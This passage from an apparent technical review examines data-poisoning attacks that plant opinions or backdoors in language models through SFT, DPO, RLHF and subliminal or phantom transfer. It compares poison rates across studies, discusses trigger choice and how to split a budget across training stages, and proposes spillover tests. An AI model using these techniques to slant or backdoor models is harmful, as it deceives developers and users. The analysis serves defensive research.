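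In the same study, best-of-N sampling with reward models trained on such pairs also amplified promotion of Tesla, Coca-Cola and Nike. The study is the closest later work to Best-of-Venom, but the researchers counted any answer containing the brand name as promotion, so they didn't measure how favourable the answers were.

### How far the result carries over

FLAN-T5 dates from 2022, and its answers in the experiment were often poor. After one round of best-of-N, the pro-Pfizer model answered a Reddit question about what size of breathing tube would suit a polar bear by saying that Pfizer makes one. A more capable model might mention a brand more naturally, or it might be harder to steer into such answers.

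On HH-RLHF, a much smaller reward model learned to prefer praise almost as well as the main one, but its preference for criticism was 54%, compared with 80% for the main model.

Baumgärtner and colleagues tried only one reinforcement method, best-of-N. They expect PPO to be vulnerable too because the reward rose throughout training. Ferbach and colleagues give a better reason. In the idealised case, t rounds of selection and retraining lead to the same model as RLHF with a drift penalty of β = 1/t. PPO should therefore also amplify a poisoned preference, although a high penalty would stop the amplification earlier. PPO experiments have so far involved planting behaviours other than sentiment, such as using the word "AI", which appeared in practically every answer in Hahm and colleagues' study.

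There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with newer models and the same measure of tone. The closest study, by Fu and colleagues, tested 22 models with 3% of HH-RLHF poisoned. It used DPO instead of a reward model, and its trigger was a fixed question at the end of the prompt. Averaged over four targets, the attack raised mentions of the target by less than one percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another, so results from one model family are weak evidence about another. The poisoned answers had to name the target but didn't have to praise it. In the three models whose answers were classified by tone, between 5% and 32% of the answers that named a target were negative. This is consistent with the finding from the contrast pairs that a name alone isn't enough to instill a chosen opinion.

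The attacker in Best-of-Venom writes the answers as well as the labels. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who, like an ordinary user, can only prompt the model and rate its answers. The attacker prompted the model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, then upvoted those answers. A few hundred such interactions were enough to plant invented facts and fake financial news. The study didn't test whether the attack can change a model's opinions, and its training methods didn't use a reward model, but it weakens the objection that users can't do much because they don't write the answers.

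The attack in Best-of-Venom differs most from a realistic one in how obvious its effects are. After three rounds, the strongest models praised their target in almost every reply, regardless of the question. When a user wanted a question to ask everyone at a staff meeting, the pro-Antifa model suggested "What's your favorite thing about Antifa?" When another user wanted to remove wood stain, a model trained against Shell for two rounds warned them about the company's products. Any developer would notice this before release. Baumgärtner and colleagues suggest that building poisoned pairs only around certain prompts might confine the effect to those prompts, as the questions about Biden did in instruction tuning, but they did not test this.

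## Direct preference optimization, and how the training methods compare

A reward model can only strengthen praise of Norvik that the language model already writes, whereas DPO trains the language model on the attacker's sentences. If a downloaded preference dataset ranks glowing answers about Norvik above neutral ones, DPO makes the glowing answers more likely from the first training step, even if the model would never have written them itself.

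### How a poisoned pair acts on the model

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, write out the gradient of the DPO loss, which determines how each pair changes the model. A single pair pushes the model in this direction:

$$\beta\, w\,\big[\nabla \log \pi(y_+ \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi(y_- \mid x)\big], \qquad w = \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)}\right)$$

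The part in brackets makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

Before training, the model and its reference copy are identical, so w is 0.5 for every pair, clean or poisoned. Absurd praise starts with the same weight as a sensible correction because DPO compares each answer only with its own starting probability. That starting probability still affects what users see. If the reference model gives a sentence a one-in-a-billion chance, making it a thousand times likelier raises that chance only to one in a million.

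The parameter β controls how far the model moves before the pairs stop pushing. Suppose a dataset compares the same two answers about Norvik many times, and the praise wins in a share q of the pairs. The loss is lowest when

$$\frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi(y_- \mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)} \left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

If praise wins 75% of the time, its odds against the neutral answer grow by a factor of 9 when β is 0.5 and by about 59,000 when β is 0.1. A short training run may end before the odds grow that much, but a lower β allows the poison to shift them further. If praise wins every time, the odds have no limit and keep growing until the developer stops training. An obscure company is therefore an easy target under DPO as well as SFT, since clean data is unlikely to contain pairs that contradict the attacker's.

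Experiments with other planted behaviours are consistent with this. Pathmanathan and colleagues found that a lower β made a Llama 2 model easier to poison. Fu and colleagues compared five preference-learning methods in an attack that made a model less helpful or less harmless. The damage averaged 30.0 points with DPO and 22.7 with IPO, a variant designed to stop the model from overfitting to the preference pairs. The averages for the other three methods were close to DPO's.

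### When the developer is the attacker

Das and colleagues made the most direct comparison of SFT and DPO for planting opinions, with more than 1,000 evaluations on Yan and colleagues' questions about Biden, OpenAI and abortion. Their attacker is the developer, who slants a model and shares it on a platform such as Hugging Face. A developer doesn't need to hide the poison from anyone who checks the data, so the poison rates range from 5% to 100% of the training set. The 5% rate is a hundred times the lowest rate at which Yan and colleagues saw an effect, so the study can't show how little poison an outsider would need.

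All the attacks started from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. Virtual prompt injection is a form of SFT, and here it used slanted answers written by GPT-4. The attacks labelled SFT and DPO used slanted answers from Llama 2 itself, and the DPO version paired each one with Llama 2's normal answer to the same question. Two other attacks added token triggers to the questions. The Composite Backdoor Attack (CBA) activates only when several code words appear together. EmbedX alters the model's internal representations of ordinary words so that those words act as triggers.

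The table shows how negative the answers were, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the attacker wanted criticism. Each figure is an average over the three targets, and the clean model scored 0.13.

| Attack | Trigger | Writer of the slanted answers | 5% poison | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual prompt injection | Topic | GPT-4 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| SFT | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.42 |
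| DPO | Topic | Llama 2 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| CBA | Token | Llama 2 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| EmbedX | Token | Llama 2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

The first two rows use the same kind of training, yet at 5% poison one attack worked well and the other had no effect. Das and colleagues credit GPT-4's better writing. The training settings also differed, but the gap suggests the source of the slanted answers can matter more than the choice between SFT and DPO.

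They also conclude that most attacks become more effective as the poison rate rises, and contrast this with earlier findings of a plateau. That is true of CBA, but virtual prompt injection was already at full strength at 5%, which looks very much like the plateau that Yan and colleagues found. SFT on Llama 2's own answers became much more effective only at 100%, where the training set contains no normal answers. Such a set doesn't teach the model to confine its criticism to the target, and the study didn't measure the model's tone on other subjects. The 0.42 may therefore describe a model that had become negative about everything.

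Llama 2 wrote the slanted answers for both DPO and SFT, so their rows are easier to compare. For all three targets, DPO produced more negative answers than SFT at rates of 5% to 50%, but fewer at 100%. The DPO loss could plausibly explain its advantage in mixed data. Most of a slanted answer is text that Llama 2 would have written anyway, and much of SFT's training goes to that text. The DPO loss subtracts a term for the normal answer to the same question, so what the two answers share largely cancels and the slant remains. But DPO also ran for three passes through the data and SFT for two, at different learning rates, so the loss may not account for the whole difference.

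### A broken model can look like a successful attack

DPO's highest score, 0.61 for Biden at 5% poison, isn't good evidence of a planted opinion. Das and colleagues also tested each model on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with four options per question, on which guessing scores about 0.25.

| Biden, DPO | Negativity | MMLU | Negativity, slant added after the normal answer | MMLU, slant added after the normal answer |
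|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model | 0.13 | 0.46 | 0.13 | 0.46 |
| 5% poison | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.43 |
| 33% | 0.35 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

In three of the four ordinary runs, the model did worse than random guessing. Users would soon abandon such a model. The judge's score is also hard to interpret, because GPT-5-nano was told to rate negativity in general, with no mention of the target, so hostile nonsense could have scored highly. The very low β of 0.01 may have contributed to the damage, since it lets the model move far from the reference.

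Without those Biden runs, DPO still has a higher average than SFT at rates of 5% to 50%, with 0.22 compared to 0.14 in the same settings. The DPO average is a real but modest increase from 0.13.

The right-hand columns come from a version in which the preferred answer was the normal one with a slanted passage added at the end. Because the preferred and rejected answers share a long opening, whose probability cancels in the loss, DPO mostly trains the model to add the passage and changes little else. The model kept nearly all of its general knowledge and still became more critical of Biden. This version is clearly better for an attacker who needs people to use the model.

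When the attacker wanted praise, ordinary DPO left the answers more negative than the clean model's in eight of twelve settings. Das and colleagues point out that Llama 2's normal answers were already positive, which leaves DPO little difference to enlarge between the preferred and rejected answers. That explains a weak effect but not one in the wrong direction. A likelier reason is that DPO also lowers the probability of the rejected answer, which here was itself friendly to the target.

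The study by Das and colleagues shows that topic triggers can plant criticism at least as well as token triggers. They conclude that topic triggers work better, but other differences between the attacks could explain the higher scores. Averaged over all rates and targets, virtual prompt injection and DPO, which use topic triggers, scored 0.37 and 0.29, while the two token attacks scored 0.21 and 0.22. However, GPT-4 wrote the data for virtual prompt injection, and the broken Biden models raise DPO's average. SFT with a topic trigger and Llama 2's own answers scored 0.21, no better than the token attacks.

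### What DPO studies of other behaviours add

Two other studies poisoned DPO data at rates closer to what an outsider might manage. They used token triggers and did not measure sentiment, so they mainly show how the effect grows with the poisoning rate and how much it depends on the model.

In three of their models, Fu and colleagues varied the poison rate r from 0.01% to 5% of the preference pairs and recorded the share f of answers containing the inserted name. They found a log-linear relation, meaning that the logarithm of f rises in a straight line with r. For Tesla in Llama 3 8B, the fit was

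$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

with r as a fraction, so 1% is 0.01. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies mentions of Tesla by about 4.2. Across the three models and two names, the multiplier ranged from 1.8 to 6.2.

Fu and colleagues' own equation implies that a tiny amount of poison has little effect, although they infer that it can change a model's behaviour dramatically. The equation predicts mentions of Tesla in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.07% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, and 4.5% at a rate of 3%. It also gives an impossible result for Trump in the same model, with mentions in 189% of answers at a rate of 3%, so the real curve must flatten before then.

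When Yan and colleagues used SFT to plant criticism of Biden, the effect rose most steeply at the lowest doses. The two results might show different parts of one S-shaped curve, with Yan and colleagues' lowest dose already past the slow start. They might also reflect the difference between inserting a name and changing an opinion. Measuring both behaviours in one model would distinguish between these explanations.

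At a poisoning rate of 3%, the attack raised Llama 2 7B's mentions of Trump by 96 percentage points but its mentions of Tesla by only 4. Larger models were more vulnerable in the Qwen 2.5 family and less vulnerable in the Yi 1.5 family. The wording of the trigger mattered as much as the name. Llama 3 8B's mentions of Tesla rose by 6 points with the usual trigger, an ordinary closing question, and by 94 with an out-of-place phrase about saving energy. A question about Norvik contains nothing out of place, so experiments with odd code words may make a topic trigger look easier to plant than it is.

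### Does DPO give way sooner than PPO?

Pathmanathan and colleagues argue that DPO is easier to poison than PPO. They added a trigger to some prompts in the harmless portion of HH-RLHF and swapped their preferred and rejected answers, so that the model would learn to give harmful answers after the trigger. In their abstract, they say that poisoning 0.5% of the data is enough for DPO, while PPO requires at least 4%.

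Those figures come from different kinds of attack. The PPO figure is from earlier work by Rando and Tramèr, and the 0.5% for DPO applies only when the attacker chooses which pairs to poison. When the poisoned pairs were chosen at random, DPO needed 4% to 5%, about the same as PPO.

To choose the pairs, Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a clean model with DPO, then picked the pairs whose ranking it had learned most strongly. Reversing the label on such a pair contradicts the rest of the data, so the weight w stays high and the pair continues to affect the model during training. After Llama 2 had trained on the data for five passes, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of its answers at 3.42 out of 5 when 0.5% of the pairs were poisoned and chosen this way, and at 3.43 when 4% were poisoned at random. The attacker therefore needed about 210 pairs instead of 1,700.

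An attacker who publishes a dataset would struggle to do this, because the best pairs depend on the model. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B shared 22% of their top pairs, but Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An insider who knows the model and the data has a much better chance. In the earlier PPO work, choosing pairs by the gap between the reward model's scores for the two responses hadn't helped. DPO therefore seems more vulnerable than PPO to a well-informed attacker, and about as vulnerable to anyone else.

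Without a trigger, getting a similar effect in the same study required reversing the labels on 25% of the data when the pairs were selected, or 50% when they were random. A topic trigger probably falls between a code word and no trigger, since the topic gives the model a recognisable cue. Neither the 0.5% nor the 25% reliably predicts how much poisoned data it would take to shift the model's opinion of Norvik.

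### Poison in more than one stage

Sanderson and colleagues tested the effects of poisoning one or more stages of post-training, using Llama 3 8B and three Qwen3 models. Poisoning only SFT made the models comply with harmful requests after a fixed phrase, but clean DPO or PPO then reduced compliance to nearly zero in every model.

The behaviour was suppressed but may not have been eliminated. The results for the smallest Qwen3 model cover poisoning of the DPO data as well as the SFT data. The SFT rates are shares of the 4,500 refusal examples, and the DPO rates are shares of the preference pairs.

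| Poison in SFT | Poison in DPO | Compliance with harmful requests after the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | 0% | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues call the two stages additive and say that splitting a fixed poisoning budget of 1.5% between them works better than using it all on DPO. The advantage is greater when measured in number of examples, because the two datasets differ in size. Half a percent of the refusal examples is about 23. If the preference set was the full harmless portion of HH-RLHF, with about 42,500 pairs, 1% of it is 425 pairs. On that assumption, the split attack used about 450 poisoned items, while the DPO-only attack used almost 640 and did slightly worse.

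With PPO, poisoning either the SFT data or 5% of the reward model's training pairs had almost no effect on its own. Poisoning both worked on the larger models but failed on the smallest. As in Baumgärtner and colleagues' experiment, the reward model seems to have needed poisoned SFT to supply answers it could reward.

The order of the stages also affects whether planted behaviour survives. In a pipeline of SFT, DPO and PPO, a clean DPO stage removed most of what SFT had planted, and a poisoned reward model could not then restore it. Behaviour planted in DPO survived into PPO when the reward model was also poisoned. When two attackers used different triggers in SFT and DPO, and a prompt contained both, the model behaved much as it did with the DPO trigger alone. If planted opinions work the same way, an attacker would do better to poison the last stage than the first.

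### Would a planted opinion survive clean training?

Sanderson and colleagues planted a behaviour that the later training was designed to remove. Their clean preference pairs mostly reward safe answers to harmful requests, so every such pair trains the model not to comply with those requests, even when the prompt lacks the trigger. A typical preference set contains no pairs that penalise praise of Norvik, and its pairs about recipes or homework can affect answers about Norvik only through whatever those subjects have in common with it.

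The reference model may even help preserve the opinion. DPO on clean data starts from the poisoned SFT model and measures change relative to it, so existing praise of Norvik doesn't count as drift. In PPO, the KL penalty discourages movement away from the poisoned model. A third method uses no preference labels. Sanderson and colleagues note that GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, can use rewards from a fixed rule, such as one that checks a sum against its known answer. No such rule can decide whether Norvik makes good cars, so this training gives an attacker little chance to plant an opinion and does little to remove an existing one.

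Some clean data would still counteract the poisoning, because preference sets tend to favor balanced and polite answers. A clean reward model trained on HH-RLHF lowered its scores for added criticism more often than for added praise, so planted hostility might fade sooner than planted praise.

The closest evidence comes from a study that planted opinions earlier, in pretraining. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), 0.1% of them poisoned. Some of the poisoned models were trained on conversations that always favored one product over its rival, such as HP printers over Epson's. After clean SFT and clean DPO, these models still favored the chosen products more often than clean models did, with no trigger in the prompt.

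A habit of replying with gibberish after a trigger also survived, in up to 100% of answers. Normal preference data doesn't specifically discourage either behaviour, which supports the idea that planted behaviour lasts longer when nothing opposes it. The study also tried to plant harmful compliance, which would have made a useful contrast, but the attempt failed even before the safety training began. 0.1% of 100 billion tokens is 100 million, far more than anyone could add unnoticed to a post-training set.

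Graf and colleagues poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining tokens to make a model favour one name over another, such as Boeing over Airbus. The table shows how much this raised the model's preference for the attacker's favourite in their name-swapping test, before and after clean SFT.

| Parameters | Rise before SFT | Rise after clean SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 |
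| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Most of the preference faded even though the clean data consisted of general chat and safety examples, with no apparent bias against Boeing. The larger models lost more of it. The last two rows could be due to chance, since each of the three pairs of rivals had only 20 test texts. However, the rise after SFT was positive in all 15 combinations of model size and poison rate, so some of the preference probably remained. The decline may also be overstated, because the models answered in the format of the poisoned text before SFT and in a chat format afterwards.

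So a planted opinion can fade even without training data that opposes it, though it probably won't vanish as completely as harmful compliance did. It is hard to predict from these studies how much would remain after clean DPO, because the poison entered in pretraining and Graf and colleagues had no DPO stage. A better test would plant criticism of Biden through SFT, then run clean DPO twice, once with normal pairs about Biden and once without any.

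### Poison rates side by side

The table collects the main rates for the three training methods. All rates are shares of the set named in the last column.

| Study and method | Behaviour | Trigger | Measure | Model | Poison rate and result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yan and colleagues, SFT | Criticism of Biden | Topic | Share of negative answers | Alpaca 7B | 0.1% of SFT examples: about 40% |
| Das and colleagues, SFT on GPT-4's answers | Criticism of OpenAI | Topic | Average negativity, 0 to 1 | Llama 2 7B | 5% of SFT examples: 0.51 |
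| Das and colleagues, SFT on own answers | Criticism of OpenAI | Topic | Average negativity, 0 to 1 | Llama 2 7B | 5% of SFT examples: 0.15 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, SFT | Harmful compliance | Token | Share of requests met | Llama 3 and Qwen3 | 2% of refusal examples: over 90%, before later training |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, RLHF (best-of-N) | Praise of six targets | None | Share of all answers that praise the target | FLAN-T5 11B | 1.0% of pairs and 5.1% of SFT examples: 71.5% |
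| Sanderson and colleagues, RLHF (PPO) | Harmful compliance | Token | Share of requests met | Llama 3 and Qwen3 | 5% of pairs: near 0%. With 2% of refusal examples as well: success on larger models |
| Das and colleagues, DPO | Criticism of OpenAI | Topic | Average negativity, 0 to 1 | Llama 2 7B | 5% of pairs: 0.20 |
| Fu and colleagues, DPO | Mentions of a name | Token | Rise in share of answers | 22 models | 3% of pairs: 1 to 82 points |
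| Pathmanathan and colleagues, DPO | Harmful answers | Token | GPT-4 rating, 1 to 5 | Llama 2 7B | 4% of pairs at random, or 0.5% chosen: about 3.4 |
| Sanderson and colleagues, DPO | Harmful compliance | Token | Share of requests met | Qwen3 1.7B | 2% of pairs: 100% |

Das and colleagues provide the fairest comparison of methods for planting an opinion. They compared SFT on the model's own answers with DPO, using the same model, questions, judge and source of answers, and the results slightly favor DPO at 5%. Sanderson and colleagues' comparison of DPO and PPO is also reasonable, since they planted the same behaviour using the same preference data, but that behaviour was harmful compliance rather than an opinion. Their 2% for DPO is roughly comparable to Pathmanathan and colleagues' 4% for random pairs, because both studies reversed labels in the same part of HH-RLHF, though they differed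 in model, trigger and measure.

Yan and colleagues report the share of negative answers, while Das and colleagues report average scores, so their results can't be compared directly. The table also doesn't show that SFT needs a tenth as much poison as RLHF, because Baumgärtner and colleagues wanted praise in answers to unrelated questions, which is much harder to get than criticism in answers about the target, and they also poisoned the SFT data. No two rows compare RLHF and DPO on sentiment with the same measure.

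## Spread to related subjects, and from text that never names the target

Poisoned data meant to turn a model against Joe Biden might also make it harsher about Kamala Harris, his vice president. Spillover is a change in what the model says about subjects other than the target. It can make an attack easier to detect, because more questions reveal the slant, and it can harm people the attacker did not mean to target. Training can also change a model's sentiment toward a target the text never names. For example, language models have come to describe the United Kingdom more favorably after training on thousands of short answers about subjects like temperature conversion and grammar.

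### What happened to the neighbours

Yan and colleagues tested for spillover with contrast prompts, which are the same kinds of question about other subjects. They picked nine subjects for each target and had ChatGPT write 200 prompts about each. They ranked the subjects by similarity to the target with an embedding model, which turns related texts into similar lists of numbers. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of negative answers from the clean model to the poisoned one.

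| Target | Change for the target | Most similar subject | Its change | Range for the other eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biden | +44.5 | Kamala Harris | +1.5 | −0.9 to +1.4 |
| OpenAI | +66.0 | DeepMind | +5.3 | 0.0 to +2.5 |
| Abortion | +22.0 | Euthanasia | +2.9 | −2.5 to +2.4 |

They conclude that the attack is highly targeted and affects similar subjects slightly more. The numbers support both claims. For each of the three targets, the most similar of the nine subjects had the largest rise. If similarity made no difference, this would happen by chance 1 time in 729. But these rises are small, at 3% of the target's own rise for Harris, 8% for DeepMind and 13% for euthanasia.

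200 prompts are too few to measure small changes in any single row. If a clean model is negative in 5% of its answers, a test of this size detects an eight-point rise about four times out of five, but usually misses a rise below about five points. Detecting a two-point rise as reliably would take more than 2,000 prompts. DeepMind's 5.3 points could therefore be chance. The OpenAI results are more suggestive as a group, since seven of the nine other organisations drew more criticism than before and none drew less. Pfizer had the second-largest rise, so the model may have become slightly more negative toward companies in general.

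The choice of subjects limits the test more than its size does. None of the nine was part of the target or closely tied to it, the way ChatGPT and Sam Altman are tied to OpenAI. The similarity ranking also oddly places Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, behind Pfizer and Bloomberg, perhaps because the embedding model had seen little text about Anthropic. The researchers report only negative answers, so the table would not show whether the attack on Biden had moved some answers about Donald Trump from neutral to positive.

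### Opinions that come in bundles

*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) found much wider spread. The researchers wrote roughly 6,000 instructions on six topics: crime and guns, the economy, gender and sexuality, immigration, race, and science. GPT-4 answered each one twice, once from the left and once from the right, without openly naming a party or ideology. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2 7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers that covered one topic and leaned one way, after removing any instruction that touched on another topic.

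To measure the result, GPT-4 labelled the models' new answers as left, right or neutral. The score for a topic is

$$S = \text{share of right-leaning answers} - \text{share of left-leaning answers}$$

which runs from −1 to 1, so training can change it by 2 at most. Both models usually moved in the intended direction on the other topics as well as the one in the training data. GPT-3.5, for example, leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. Some of the shifts after right-leaning training came close to the maximum of 2.

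These results may differ from Yan and colleagues' partly because of the other training data. The main experiment used only slanted answers, so the data had no examples showing where the slant should stop. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, poisoned answers made up 1% of an otherwise normal dataset. But Chen and colleagues report that their effect persisted when slanted answers were only 2% of the training data, so dilution can't be the whole explanation.

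The kind of opinion probably matters more. In American politics, someone's view on immigration is a good clue to their view on guns, and a language model is trained on millions of texts in which such views appear together. A right-leaning answer about immigration therefore fits a right-leaning author, who would also have opinions about science. Criticism of OpenAI is a much weaker clue to what its author thinks of Toyota.

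Yan and colleagues' abortion results are a weak test of this idea. If the model poisoned against abortion had become generally more conservative, it should have criticised LGBTQ+ rights and gun control more, and capital punishment less. Criticism of capital punishment did fall, by 2.5 points, but criticism of the other two also fell, by half a point each. But the poisoned answers were mild, whereas Chen and colleagues trained on openly opposed political positions. An attacker who criticised Biden in partisan terms might well cause more spillover than one who called him a poor manager. It would be easy to compare the two directly.

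Later work has focused on teaching models finer shades of ideology. In *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) fine-tuned three models on positions from progressive left to conservative right. The models expressed these positions much better after fine-tuning than when instructed in the prompt. The training data combined several tasks, including ranking statements, completing party manifestos and interpreting bills in Congress, so the study is a good test of how precisely a model can learn an ideology but a poor test of whether an opinion on one issue spreads to others.

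### A better spillover test

Suppose a developer suspects that someone has poisoned a model in favour of Norvik, the fictional carmaker. A useful test would cover at least four kinds of subject:

| Subject | Example | What a change would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the target | Norvik's founder, or its best-selling car | The model treats the company and its associates as one subject |
| Near neighbour | A third carmaker from the same country | The model has learned to praise a category |
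| Rival | Halden | Praise for one company has become criticism of the other |
| Far neighbour | A regional bank | The model has become more positive in general |

The results for these groups should stay separate. If other carmakers gained five points and Halden lost five, an average over all of them would show no spillover. Each subject also needs a figure from a clean model, because starting points vary. In Yan and colleagues' tests, the clean model answered negatively 52.2% of the time about censorship and 0.5% of the time about LGBTQ+ rights. The test should also include a control trained on normal answers about Norvik, like the one Yan and colleagues used for Biden. Unprompted mentions of Norvik, such as those that poisoned reward models encouraged, are a different problem and need their own count.

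### Subliminal learning

All the poisoned answers so far stated the opinion openly. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a trait from text that has no visible connection to it. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025, and *Nature* published their paper in 2026. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, use the same basic procedure:

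1. A model receives an instruction to love cats, say, and becomes the teacher.
2. The teacher writes thousands of number sequences, and the researchers remove anything that refers to cats.
3. A fresh copy of the original model, the student, trains on the sequences.
4. The researchers ask the student 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" and count how often it names cats.

The student names cats much more often than before. The effect normally requires the teacher and student to start as the same model. When Cloud and colleagues trained Qwen on data from GPT-4o, a different model, the effect almost disappeared. This suggests that the numbers contain patterns that reflect the teacher's internal workings and influence only closely related models.

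Blank and colleagues identify that trace as a steering vector. While a model reads and writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list that someone adds to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The researchers took the average difference that the instruction makes:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \text{average of } \big[h(\text{"love cats"}, x) - h(\text{neutral}, x)\big]$$

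where h is the model's activations for prompt x. They also measured how training had changed the student's activations under the neutral instruction. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while it wrote the numbers, students learned almost nothing about cats. Undoing the change along the student's vector removed more than half of its new preference.

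The account explains why some traits fail to transfer. Across 16 animals, the more an animal's vector changed the original model's answers, the more the students tended to prefer that animal after training (a correlation of 0.75). For four animals, including frogs and giraffes, neither the vector nor the training had an effect.

It also explains why the effect usually spreads only between related models. A vector for "loves cats" makes a model talk about cats, but it also slightly distorts unrelated output, such as numbers, in a way that differs from model to model. Blank and colleagues took OLMo, an open American model, and added its own vector for a trait. This made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had generated with the same trait.

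Subliminal learning would be hard to use against a developer because the attacker needs a model closely related to the one the developer will train. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, it also appeared only with LoRA, not with full fine-tuning.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues transferred a hidden preference between unrelated models by using ordinary answers instead of numbers. In *Phantom Transfer*, a teacher model told to admire the target wrote very brief replies to Alpaca's prompts. The researchers discarded replies with a recognisable link to the target and trained student models on the rest. Most of the remaining replies look harmless. For example, one pro-UK reply defines an API as "A software intermediary."

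The experiments used two teachers, four targets and four students. The table shows the results with Gemma 3 12B as the teacher. The first number in each cell is the narrow count, the percentage of 50 answers that named the target as the model's favourite. The second is the wide count, which also accepts a few related names. Students trained on clean answers from the same teacher scored 4% or less on both.

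| Target | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemma 3 12B | OLMo 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 80 / 84 | 66 / 84 | 62 / 86 | 42 / 92 |
| Ronald Reagan | 84 / 84 | 76 / 70 | 92 / 90 | 74 / 82 |
| Joseph Stalin | 16 / 47 | 65 / 78 | 18 / 45 | 2 / 8 |
| United Kingdom | 44 / 52 | 46 / 50 | 34 / 36 | 10 / 20 |

The narrow count averages 51% here and 37% with GPT-4.1 as the teacher. GPT-4.1's pro-Stalin answers had almost no effect on any student, possibly because the model wouldn't role-play an admirer. In a further test with Gemma 3 12B's answers, Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time, Llama 3.1 8B 74%, and Gemma 4 12B only 6%, although Gemma 4 12B comes from the same family as the teacher.

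These students lost some general ability. On MMLU-Pro, a hard multi-subject exam, GPT-4.1 mini scored 56% after training on Gemma's clean answers and between 23% and 36% after training on its poisoned ones. The losses were much smaller with GPT-4.1 as the teacher. The damage doesn't explain why a model would name Reagan rather than some other president, but it would make the models with the strongest results harder to use in a real product.

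The attack also needs far more poisoned data than one that slants the text openly. In the main experiments, the poisoned teacher model wrote all the answers, and the strength of the effect depended on the share of answers that were poisoned. The most plausible attacker is therefore whoever runs the model that writes a developer's whole training set.

#### Thirty public figures

To test how widely this works, the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write 10,000 answers in favour of each of 30 public figures, then trained Gemma 3 students of three sizes. They asked each student 50 questions about whom it most admired. In the largest student (27 billion parameters), 23 of the 30 figures gained, but only 11 by ten points or more. In each of the two smaller students, six figures gained that much.

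Neil Armstrong gained the most in the largest student model, 54 points, followed by Nelson Mandela and Leonardo da Vinci with 48 each. George Orwell, Pablo Picasso and Angela Merkel gained nothing. The model's opinions before training don't explain these differences well. In head-to-head comparisons, it had preferred Richard Feynman to about 70% of the other figures and Armstrong to about 40%, yet Feynman gained only two points.

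The choice of questions may explain more of the difference between Armstrong and Merkel. Half were general, and the rest asked for the greatest explorer, the most influential scientist and so on. Armstrong is a plausible answer to several of these, while Merkel would have to be chosen over every other leader in history. Her zero therefore doesn't rule out more positive sentiment toward her.

#### Why open questions carry more

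Some prompts left the teacher more freedom than others. The researchers had a model rate how many different good answers each prompt allowed, then built pro-Catholic training sets from prompts with high and medium ratings. After training on 5,000 answers to the most open prompts, the student named Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% for the same number of answers to the medium-rated prompts. A request for a metaphor for helplessness or a description of a scary situation gives a teacher that admires Catholicism many small choices of word and image, whereas a question about the capital of Spain has one correct answer regardless of what the teacher believes.

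### When the attack hits a neighbour

The wide count is the best evidence of spillover in these experiments. It includes any mention of "Christian" or "Orthodox" for Catholicism; Lenin, Putin and Khrushchev for Stalin; Bush and Coolidge for Reagan; and Ireland for the United Kingdom. After pro-Stalin training, GPT-4.1 named Stalin in 16% of its answers and Stalin or one of the other three leaders in 47%, so it apparently chose the other three about twice as often as Stalin.

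The wide count is lower than the narrow one in a few cells, such as 70% against 76% for Reagan in GPT-4.1 mini. That would be impossible if both counts used the same answers, because any answer that passes the narrow check also passes the wide one. The most likely explanation is that the researchers generated a separate set of answers for each count. With only 50 answers in a set, a gap of six points could easily arise by chance. If the sets were separate, subtracting the narrow count from the wide one gives only a rough estimate of how often a student named a neighbour.

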